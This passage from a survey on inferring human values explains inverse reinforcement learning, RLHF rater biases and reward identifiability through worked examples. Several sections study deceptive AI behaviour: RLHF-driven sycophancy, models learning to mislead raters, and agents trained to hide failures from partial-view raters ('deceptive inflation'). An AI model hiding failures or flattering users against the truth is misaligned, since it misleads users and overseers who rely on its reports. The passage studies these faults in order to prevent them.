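Long plans are especially difficult to learn from. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last one. Writing lowers her utility by 1 on any day, and finishing early is slightly better, so a perfect chooser would start on the first day or not at all. After she had waited six days, a learner that allowed only for random noise assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less than 1 to her. When she finally wrote it, the learner inferred that she was very noisy, and its estimate returned to about where it had started. Nine days of observation had yielded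 almost no information about how much she cared. A learner that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring. The Boltzmann model's guarantee did not apply to her because her most frequent action, waiting, was never the best one.

Choosing the human model that best predicts behavior could make the inferred reward less accurate. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her real goal could reach 100%, but if it also wrongly predicts that she will take two days off, its accuracy drops to 98% and the first model is chosen. The first model's mistake becomes obvious only when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, for example, that model would wrongly predict that she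 would carry on with the boring task.

One could object that the way she works would reveal her purpose, so a learner that understood her purpose would predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but note that a similar expectation failed in language research. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree-like structure, but models that ignored this structure were better at predicting the next word.

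Steinhardt and Evans's last example is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment were available. A learner that infers he values smoking would correctly predict his behavior in many circumstances, including ones that never arise. Yet most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They base this judgment on their experience of addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this experience would be easy to turn into a formal assumption for a learner.

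## Several environments, several demonstrators and chosen questions

The learner that took Greta's driving as a dislike of trains could have corrected its mistake by watching her for a few weeks after the railway line reopened. Researchers have extended this idea by watching one person in several environments, combining the records of several people, and asking about what the records leave unclear. Such data can remove almost all the ambiguity about what someone wants if the learner's human model is right, but they help much less if it is wrong, unless the learner also gets a new assumption about the person's mistakes.

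### Nadia under two sets of rules

The record of Nadia's ordinary evenings fits both the real Nadia and the shaped one, who enjoys going to bed and does not care how she feels in the morning. Let D be her reward for going to bed minus her reward for watching, and let M be her reward for a rested morning minus her reward for a tired one. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, her log odds of going to bed are D + 0.5M. She goes to bed on 73% of evenings, so D + 0.5M = 1. Both the real Nadia, with D = −1 and M = 4, and the shaped one, with D = 1 and M = 0, satisfy this equation.

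| Situation | Log odds of going to bed | Real Nadia goes to bed | Shaped Nadia goes to bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | D + 0.5M | 73% | 73% |
| Work starts at noon | D | 27% | 73% |
| Each step takes twice as long | D + 0.25M | 50% | 73% |

When work starts at noon, she wakes up rested whatever she does, so only D affects her choice. The learner sees her go to bed on 27% of these evenings and infers that D = −1, and therefore that M = 4. The learner has to assume that a rested morning is worth the same to her after an episode as after an early night. Changing the discount factor also works. If each step took twice as long, the morning's weight would fall to 0.25, and her choices would give D + 0.25M = 0, which again leads to D = −1 and M = 4.

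Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the general case for people who follow the causal entropy model. They proved that a reward function fits a policy π in one environment exactly when it has the form

R(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can assign any number to each state, so one number per state remains free. Cao and colleagues show that with two discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, the only remaining freedom is to add the same constant to every reward. The records could also come from two people who share a reward function, the case that *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines.

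Some changes of dynamics don't help. Suppose Nadia has a 90% chance of a rested morning if she goes to bed and a 30% chance if she watches, and a party next door reduces these to 70% and 10%. Going to bed raises her chance by 60 points with or without the party, so her log odds are D + 0.3M either way, and the learner finds out nothing new. In general, two environments are not enough if shaping the true rewards with one potential in the first and another in the second produces the same false rewards, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

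### Experiments on a perfect chooser

A learner can learn more from several environments if it designs them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers a perfect chooser whose surroundings an experimenter can rearrange, as a psychologist rearranges a maze for a mouse.

Suppose Nadia never makes a mistake, and we set the value of sleep to 1 and the value of television to 0. An experimenter could find out what a novel is worth to her by letting her choose between the novel and a gamble with an even chance of sleep or television. If she takes the novel, it is worth at least 0.5, and the next gamble offers a 75% chance of sleep. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices determine the value to within a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can create any dynamics, a logarithmic number of experiments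 recovers the whole reward function as fully as is theoretically possible. If the experimenter has only a fixed set of environments, repeatedly picking the most informative one is close to optimal.

Even then, the learner cannot determine the scale of her rewards or any constant added to all of them, but this is harmless. Complete indifference also still fits whatever she does. A learner that always recognized indifferent people would therefore misjudge some people who do care, so Amin and Singh require the learner to succeed only with people who are not indifferent.

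All these results concern missing information. Cao and colleagues also allow for a known amount of noise, but neither paper allows for bias.

### A bias that is the same everywhere

Now suppose that cliffhangers tempt Nadia again, adding 2 to the apparent value of watching. She goes to bed on 27% of ordinary evenings and on 5% of evenings before a noon start. The learner solves D + 0.5M = −1 and D = −3. It correctly gets M = 4, but the true value of D is −1. Its values predict her behavior perfectly in every environment where cliffhangers tempt her equally strongly, so watching her in more of them will never reveal the mistake. On ordinary evenings it will recommend television when she should sleep.

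Other biases do show in behavior, though sometimes only faintly. Suppose instead that Nadia discounts hyperbolically, so that a morning one, two, three or four steps away has a weight of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5. A learner that assumes exponential discounting but can adjust γ will fit her behavior at the first three delays exactly. It infers γ = 0.5, M = 2.67 and D = −0.33, though the true M and D are 4 and −1. At the fourth delay it predicts that she will go to bed on 45.8% of evenings, but she does so on 45.0%. Detecting that difference would take more than 10,000 evenings.

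If the learner assumes nothing about the planner, more environments don't help. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, every reward function still fits the behavior, including the negation of the true one.

### Choosing which environments to watch

Demonstrations are often hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight of an object, for instance, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore ask which environments a learner should pick from a fixed list. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the expert follows the causal entropy model with a known amount of noise.

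Their learner first goes through the list in order until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then calculates how strongly the expert's behavior in each environment depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and selects the environment where this dependence is greatest for the next demonstration. If it already had demonstrations from many of Nadia's ordinary evenings, it would choose an evening before a noon start.

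Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner's worst loss in any listed environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the warm-up, so near-duplicates on the list do little harm after that. If the learner instead takes environments in turn throughout, their bound grows with the length of the list. An additional loss may remain in an unlisted environment, because behavior there can depend on something that no listed environment reveals.

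The tests used simulated experts. With a list of 100 random mazes, a version of the method without the warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60, so the warm-up was probably longer than necessary. In another test, learners saw 100 demonstrations and then faced 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was 0.126 for a learner that actively chose from a varied list of ten environments without a warm-up, 0.196 for one that took the ten in turn, and 0.244 for one that had seen only one environment.

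The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random there, which showed that it valued all the other squares equally. A real person might look for a gap in the wall or give up, so mazes that reveal a lot about a simulated expert could mislead the learner about a person.

Villin and colleagues also consider a slightly mistaken expert. They assume that she behaves as the model predicts for a reward function close to her own, which is the same in every environment. The learner then recovers this nearby function instead of the true one. Part of the learner's loss shrinks with more data, but the rest is proportional to the expert's own loss and remains however many demonstrations the learner sees. The assumption also covers an expert whose noise level differs from the one the learner assumes, because her behavior depends only on β times her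 reward. In that case, the upper limit on the expert's loss grows with the square of the relative error in β.

If Nadia felt only a slight pull from cliffhangers, she would fit this description. A hyperbolic discounter generally would not, because no single reward function reproduces that person's behavior in every environment. The method therefore handles noise and missing information, but it works only when the bias is small, and it cannot correct the bias.

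### Demonstrators who lose at most a declared amount

Kim and colleagues assume a limit on each demonstrator's loss instead of modeling the planner, so their method can learn from people who make large and very different mistakes. Someone has to declare a limit εₖ for each demonstrator k. The learner keeps every reward function under which no demonstrator loses more than her limit.

To turn this into a constraint, let dₖ(s,a) be the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. Her average reward per step is then Σ dₖ(s,a)R(s,a). The best possible average is harder to calculate, because it involves a maximum over all policies. Kim and colleagues avoid the maximum by looking for a function v that assigns a number to each state and satisfies

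v(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action.

Any such v(s) is at least as high as what the best policy can earn from s onward, and the lowest such v equals it. A reward function R therefore respects all the limits exactly when some v satisfies both this condition and

(1 − γ)E[v(starting state)] − Σ dₖ(s,a)R(s,a) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

The factor 1 − γ converts a total into an average per step. Both conditions are linear in R and v, so standard software can search for solutions. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be nonnegative and add up to 1, because a limit is meaningful only if the scale of the rewards is fixed.

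Marek's ride home shows how the limits work, though we leave his rewards on their original scale. The shortcut is worth 5.4 plus the fun of riding it, and the road is worth 7.2. Marek always takes the shortcut, while his neighbor Irena, who has the same reward function, always takes the road. The fun is actually worth 1, so Marek loses 0.8 and Irena loses nothing. A limit on his loss sets a minimum value for the fun, and a limit on hers sets a maximum.

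| Marek's limit | Irena's limit | Possible value of the fun | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 to 1.8 | The road, or a tie |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 to 2.3 | Could be either |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.8 to 2.3 | The shortcut, or a tie |

In the first row, the limits match the real losses, and the learner recommends the right route. In the second row, the limits are too high, so the true value remains possible but the learner can't determine which route is better. In the third row, Marek's limit is too low, so the learner rules out the true value and recommends the wrong route. If the fun were known to be worth 0, 1 or 3, none of these values would fit, and the learner could at least detect that something was wrong.

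Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator narrows the set of reward functions exactly when at least one function still in the set would give her a loss above her limit. If Irena also took the shortcut, with the same limit as Marek, she would add nothing. The learner would have no maximum for the fun, so their shared mistake would leave it uncertain but not mislead it.

Two further theorems state when the learner recovers what it needs. Both assume that no limit is low enough to exclude a correct reward function. They measure how much the truly best policy could lose under any reward function still in the set.

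- **Close demonstrators.** This loss is at most the average limit of some mixture of demonstrators, plus the total difference between the mixture's shares of time and those of the best policy. It is small if one demonstrator is nearly perfect and has a low limit.
- **Varied demonstrators.** Nobody has to be nearly perfect if the demonstrators together expose every seriously wrong reward function. Take any function under which the best policy would lose more than δ. There must be a demonstrator whose loss under some correct function is already within δ of her limit, and moving from that function to the wrong one must favor the best policy over hers. The wrong function then puts her over her limit, so the learner discards it. Under every function that remains, the best policy loses at most δ.

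A reward function that values everything equally always stays in the set, because every policy is optimal under it. It satisfies both guarantees but is useless to a helper. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the function in the set that most favors the demonstrators over a policy known to be much worse.

They tested the method on a simulated 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the best policy's loss under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard causal-entropy method, the loss barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550. The standard method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of these demonstrators ignored any given portal. In a test with a small language model, each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model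 ranked a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the standard method.

The method can handle both noise and bias without a description of either, but only because someone has already set limits on how much worse they make the demonstrator's choices. If nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild ones and tightening them while monitoring performance. This is practical for arithmetic, where anyone can check the answers, but much harder when the aim is to find out what someone values, because there may be nothing to check against.

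### Features that people neglect

A learner can also ask people about what they may have overlooked. Suppose Samir is showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. He concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and passes a laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. The robot can't tell whether he doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, extend the Boltzmann formula to this situation:

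P(path) is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(path)).

Here φᵢ measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much Samir cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much he attends to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects what he does. Suppose two paths differ only in their distance from the laptop, and the safer one is worth 2 more to him. If his attention is 0.5, he takes it 73% of the time. A robot that assumes an attention of 1 infers that the difference is worth only 1 to him. If his attention were 0, he would choose at random, and the robot would conclude that he didn't care at all. More demonstrations of the same kind would not correct these errors, so neglect biases the robot's estimates and doesn't just add noise to them.

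To find neglected features, the robot measures how much each one varies between demonstrations, since people keep a feature fairly constant when they attend to it. It compares this variation with the variation in simulations where the demonstrator either attends to the feature or ignores it. Before the robot asks about a feature, a language model removes those that most people would consider irrelevant to the task. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It assumes that people paid little attention to the named feature in the old demonstrations and pay a lot of attention to it in the new ones.

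The robot needs that assumption to separate attention from desire. If Samir's attention rises to 1 after the request, he takes the safer path 88% of the time, and the robot correctly infers a value of 2. If he exaggerates to make his point and his attention rises to 2, he takes it 98% of the time, and the robot infers a value of 4.

Merker and colleagues tested the requests with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. All knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. Each person gave three demonstrations in each of two tasks under each of three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed the path it would take, or named the neglected feature. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's choice of paths, on a scale where 1 is the difference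 between the worst path and the best.

| Condition | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot shows its path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only condition that improved the robot's choices on average, and its advantage over the other conditions was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Differences in workload and preference were not significant. The improvement was small and depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the robot gave every feature equal weight, the demonstrations that followed a named feature changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When it used the uneven weights in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Most of the measured benefit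 therefore came from telling the robot what people were attending to, although participants reported concentrating on the named feature.

The study did not test whether the robot can detect neglect in real people. The researchers supplied the initial demonstrations, and the robot always named the right feature.

### Asking for comparisons instead

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot show two paths and ask which is better, so that people don't have to demonstrate a feature they have already struggled with. The robot keeps what earlier demonstrations showed about the features people attended to, discards what they seemed to show about neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks the question expected to reduce its remaining uncertainty the most.

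Discarding evidence helps here because the evidence is biased. A standard learner starts with a very low estimate of how much Samir cares about the laptop, and has to use its first questions to correct it. In simulations, the new method's reward was 13.0% higher than the standard learner's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. A version that only set aside the irrelevant features improved less, which suggests that much of the gain came from dropping the misleading evidence about neglected ones. But if the robot wrongly classified a feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and started from a worse position.

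Another 12 people answered ten questions in each of two tasks. The questions were tested with and without the new starting beliefs, and with and without an explanation that named the neglected feature. Each change significantly improved the inferred reward (p < 0.001), and the two together worked better than either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. As in the earlier study, the researchers assigned the goals and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the results show how well targeted questions work after a correct diagnosis.

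The explanations can also introduce a bias. If Samir thinks only about the laptop when he compares two paths, his answers don't show how he would trade distance from the laptop against keeping the cup level. In simulations where people had neglected one feature, explanations raised the reward over the first few questions, but the reward then fell as the robot gave that feature too much weight. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but have not tested this. One of their participants was already unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

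## People who compare AI answers

Merker and colleagues' robot asked people which of two paths was better. AI companies ask the same kind of question about chatbots' answers, on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the demonstrators are people called raters, and their behavior is comparing pairs of answers. A program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and further training makes the chatbot produce high-scoring answers.

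Comparing answers doesn't require raters to plan, so it avoids some of the problems with inferring values from people's actions. But raters can still be biased, and if they regularly prefer the wrong answer, the reward model learns to score it higher.

### How a small majority becomes a rule

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

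This is Boltzmann rationality for two options, with β = 1. Suppose a user writes that he thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the chatbot can either agree or correct him. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees, its learned reward is higher than the correction's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot that maximizes this reward agrees with him every time, although 40% of the raters preferred the correction.

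The formula treats those 40% as slips by people who find the flattering answer slightly better. But the other 60% may have made the mistake, or the raters may belong to two groups with firm, opposing views. Hiring more raters makes the 0.41 figure more precise but doesn't show which explanation is right.

In practice, developers limit how far training can move a chatbot from its earlier behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized version of this training, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(k × reward), where k is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the chatbot originally agreed with the user half the time, it agrees 60% of the time at k = 1, 88% at k = 5 and 98% at k = 10.

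A real chatbot can agree or disagree in many ways, so training may not make it more flattering even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters, the effect of weak optimization depends on the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer. Suppose there are ten equally likely corrections. The flattering answer beats nine of them by 60 to 40 but loses to the tenth, which is unusually clear, by 99 to 1. The average is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10 = −0.09, so training makes agreement slightly rarer.

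They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

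### What raters favor

Some of the disagreement among raters is ordinary noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Raters who picked their usual favorite 80% of the time would produce the same figure, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A shared preference for answers that agree with them would be a more serious problem.

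Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that raters tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Newer evidence complicates this finding. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three public datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 test items.

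| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the answers | Crowdworkers imagining they wrote the request | Users of a public website | Raters in five countries |
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
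| Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, almost the same rate as in the Great Wall example. But many of the users were right, and preferring agreement with a true claim isn't a mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters teach chatbots to flatter. They add that a reward model could still learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where agreement was appropriate.

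The figure of +23.4 is harder to excuse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they share the misconception in the prompt. Chatbot Arena's users do this, so its result fits the conjecture, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

The evidence on length also varies. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers were barely longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters versus 940. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages, people picked the longer answer as more relevant most often in Hindi, 85.6% of the time. Longer answers may contain more relevant material, so a preference for them isn't always a bias.

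*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored answers for harmlessness and accuracy. Even among these experts, length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of their preferences than the two safety scores did. The most preferred model received failing scores for harmlessness 18% of the time, while a model ranked second to last received them 6.8% of the time. The models did not all face the same cases, so these two figures don't show which model is safer. The finding about what explained the clinicians' preferences is more informative, because they could recognize a harmful answer when asked about harm.

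Replacing comparisons with checklists can make things worse. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers judged legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. They picked the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time when comparing two documents, but scored it higher only 54.2% of the time when using detailed checklists.

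The evidence about confidence is less direct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) is about how much people rely on an answer, not whether they prefer it in a comparison, but a rater who trusts a confident wrong answer is likely to prefer it too.

Raters also can't penalize errors they don't notice. An early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), used reading-comprehension and programming tasks whose answers a computer could check. It compared how often people approved of a model's output with how often the output was correct, before and after RLHF. The paper concludes that the training made models better at convincing people without a matching gain in correctness.

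Companies often check raters by seeing whether they agree with each other. This finds careless raters but not shared biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could create such biases, since people who work under the same conditions may all err in the same direction.

### Raters who want different things

Raters may also disagree because they have different values. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the ratings but doesn't reach the learner, such as who the rater was or which instructions she followed. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the learned reward ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the votes against the others.

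Suppose the chatbot could give a third answer about the Great Wall, a blunt correction. 60% of raters rank the flattering answer first, the tactful correction second and the blunt one last. The other 40% rank the tactful correction first, the blunt one second and the flattering answer last.

| | Against flattery | Against tactful correction | Against blunt correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
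| Flattery | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tactful correction | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt correction | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learned reward is now about 0.31 higher for the tactful correction than for flattery, although 60% of raters still prefer flattery when they compare the two directly. Adding the blunt correction, which hardly anyone wants, has reversed the result. The majority could exploit this by pretending to prefer the blunt correction to the tactful one. The tactful correction's average would then fall to 40%, and flattery would come first.

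A helper would usually want to know how answers rank on average, counting how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons are enough to recover this ranking if the differences between people's valuations and the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under a mild condition on that distribution. In general, no method can recover the ranking from comparisons alone.

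Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning it is then worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 on average. But if each user votes for the answer that is better for her, 80% of the votes go against mentioning the grant, and the learned reward is 1.39 lower for mentioning it than for leaving it out. If the low-income students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave the grant out, but the votes would be the same. Asking people how much they value each answer would solve the problem, provided they all used the scale the same way.

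A learner can at least find out where hidden differences matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible values instead of one score. They used data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the models which was which. They tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to obtain harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of these prompts. One of the new models did so on 13.4% when each answer was scored by the low end of its range, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only 2 points lower.

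The theorems don't separate values from biases. If every rater has a weakness for flattery, that weakness counts as part of what they value, so the average that the learner is meant to recover includes the bias.

### Raters who see part of the work

Many AI systems now carry out tasks on a computer, and a rater may see only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who follow the Boltzmann formula but have to guess what happened.

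Suppose an AI agent may try to install a program. Not trying is worth 0 to the user, a failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden message is worth −6 because he won't know that anything needs fixing. An empty log could mean that the agent didn't try or that it hid a failure. If the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that it didn't try, she values an empty log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. With β = 1, she prefers it to a visible error 99% of the time. A learner that assumes she saw everything estimates the value of a hidden failure as −0.6 rather than −6, so training teaches the agent to hide its failures.

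Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent gets a higher score by making the rater overestimate its work more than she would under the best policy. In the opposite problem, *overjustification*, the agent does worse work to stop her from underestimating it. For example, if the rater assumes that an empty log means the agent did nothing, the agent may fill the log with details that the user doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine what the rater sees, and RLHF replaces a truly best policy with a worse one, the worse policy has at least one of these faults.

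The learner can do better if it knows what raters believe when they see each log. If it also knows that a visible error is worth −5, the comparisons give it the equation

0.9 × (value of not trying) + 0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) = −0.6.

The true values of 0 and −6 satisfy this, but so do −0.7 and +0.3, which would make hiding a failure good. As in Hana's walks to the bakery, beliefs are hard to separate from desires, but here even knowing the beliefs isn't enough. The learner also needs another fact, such as that not trying is worth 0.

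In general, the feedback can't rule out a change to the values if the change cancels out in the rater's expectations and some reward function could produce it. Lang and colleagues show that such changes exist in their version of the hidden-error example. In their example with unwanted details, no reward function could produce the only change that wouldn't affect the ratings, so the feedback determines everything that matters.

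If everything else is known, a small enough error about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. For example, if not trying is known to be worth 0 and the learner assumes the rater's suspicion is 11% when it is actually 10%, it infers that a hidden failure is worth −5.5 instead of −6. The same one-point error matters more if raters are very trusting. If the true figure were 1% and the learner assumed 2%, it would infer that a hidden failure is half as bad as it is. If raters never suspected a hidden failure, their ratings would contain no information about how bad one is.

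Lang and colleagues tested four small cases with simulated raters. A learner that knew the raters' beliefs found the best policy in three of them, once by luck, and an ordinary learner found it in none. Real raters' beliefs differ from person to person, and somebody would have to measure them.

### How far to trust each kind of feedback

A person may compare answers carefully but demonstrate a task clumsily, so a learner that uses both kinds of feedback should not assume the same β for each. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β separately for each kind of feedback by first giving people goals that the learner knew.

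They found that assuming too high a β does more harm than assuming too low a one. Suppose one answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's, and a rater picks the worse answer. A learner that assumes β = 1 gives this choice a probability of 27%, but one that assumes β = 5 gives it only 0.7%, so it treats the same mistake as much stronger evidence against the true reward.

In simulated grids, fitting β also helped with some biases that the formula doesn't describe. It reduced regret when demonstrators were short-sighted or judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not when they were optimistic. A learner that knew the exact bias often did much better.

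Fitting β can reveal a bias toward flattery but can't correct it. If a test with known answers showed that raters chose the correct answer only 40% of the time, the best nonnegative β would be 0, and the learner would ignore their ratings. If the test mixed these questions with many on which the raters did well, the fitted β would be positive, which would hide the bias.

Ghosal and colleagues found, to their surprise, that comparisons reveal more than demonstrations at low β, even when people are equally noisy at both. Suppose Marek has ten routes home. His favorite is worth 1 and the others 0, and the learner knows that the favorite is either the lake route or the hill route. With β = 1, he takes one of the eight other routes on 68% of days, and the learner learns nothing from those rides. If it asks him to compare the lake and hill routes, every answer is informative. With a high β, he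 nearly always takes his favorite, so this advantage disappears. Demonstrations are then better if any of the ten routes could be the favorite, because a single ride can identify it.

Comparisons have another advantage when someone is wrong about the dynamics. A demonstration depends on what a person expects to happen, but a comparison of two completed rides depends only on how much he likes each one. Optimistic Marek always takes the muddy shortcut because he underestimates his chance of falling. Suppose the learner shows him recordings of three whole rides: the shortcut without a fall, worth 10, the road, worth 7.2, and the shortcut with a fall, worth −8. With β = 0.1, he picks the shortcut without a fall over the road 57% of the time, and the road over the shortcut with a fall 82% of the time. From these rates, the learner infers differences in value of 2.8 and 15.2. Given that he actually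 falls on 20% of days, it calculates that the shortcut is worth 0.8 × 2.8 − 0.2 × 15.2 = −0.8 compared with the road. It correctly recommends the road and needs no information about his optimism to do so.

This works only if he judges what he sees. If the recordings stopped halfway, he would have to guess how each ride ended, and his optimism would affect the comparison too.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned goals. The controls for the demonstrations were slippery, while the comparisons were easy. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations and did not worsen what it inferred from comparisons. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study had few participants and one deliberately difficult interface, so it is better evidence that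 β can differ between kinds of feedback than of how much it usually differs.

### What language models expect of people

A language model that helps a user also has to work out what she wants, so it relies on an implicit model of people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this implicit model in two ways in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*.

First, they asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. People's actual choices correlated at 0.48 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule, but only at 0.61 with what people chose. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were less rational but no more accurate.

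In the second test, the language models saw 47 choices between sets of candies and judged how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with that of a model that assumes people choose rationally apart from noise, and at 0.97 with people's rankings. People also treat each other as more rational than they are. Human reviewers may therefore approve of a language model's conclusions about what someone wants even when both they and the model have mistaken a bias for a preference. This limits how far a developer can rely on language models for normative assumptions, as Armstrong suggested.

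Liu and colleagues ran these tests in 2024, on models that are now old. Two later studies examine the choices that models make themselves, which may differ from the choices they expect people to make. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models that reason before answering maximize expected gains by default, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that the risky choices of leading reasoning models are close to rational.

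*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that models instructed to act like humans reproduced people's biases accurately. But they mostly failed to match how those biases changed, or stayed the same, when a more complicated conversation came before the choice. A model may therefore reproduce people's general preference for the status quo and still be wrong about when that bias explains a particular person's choice.
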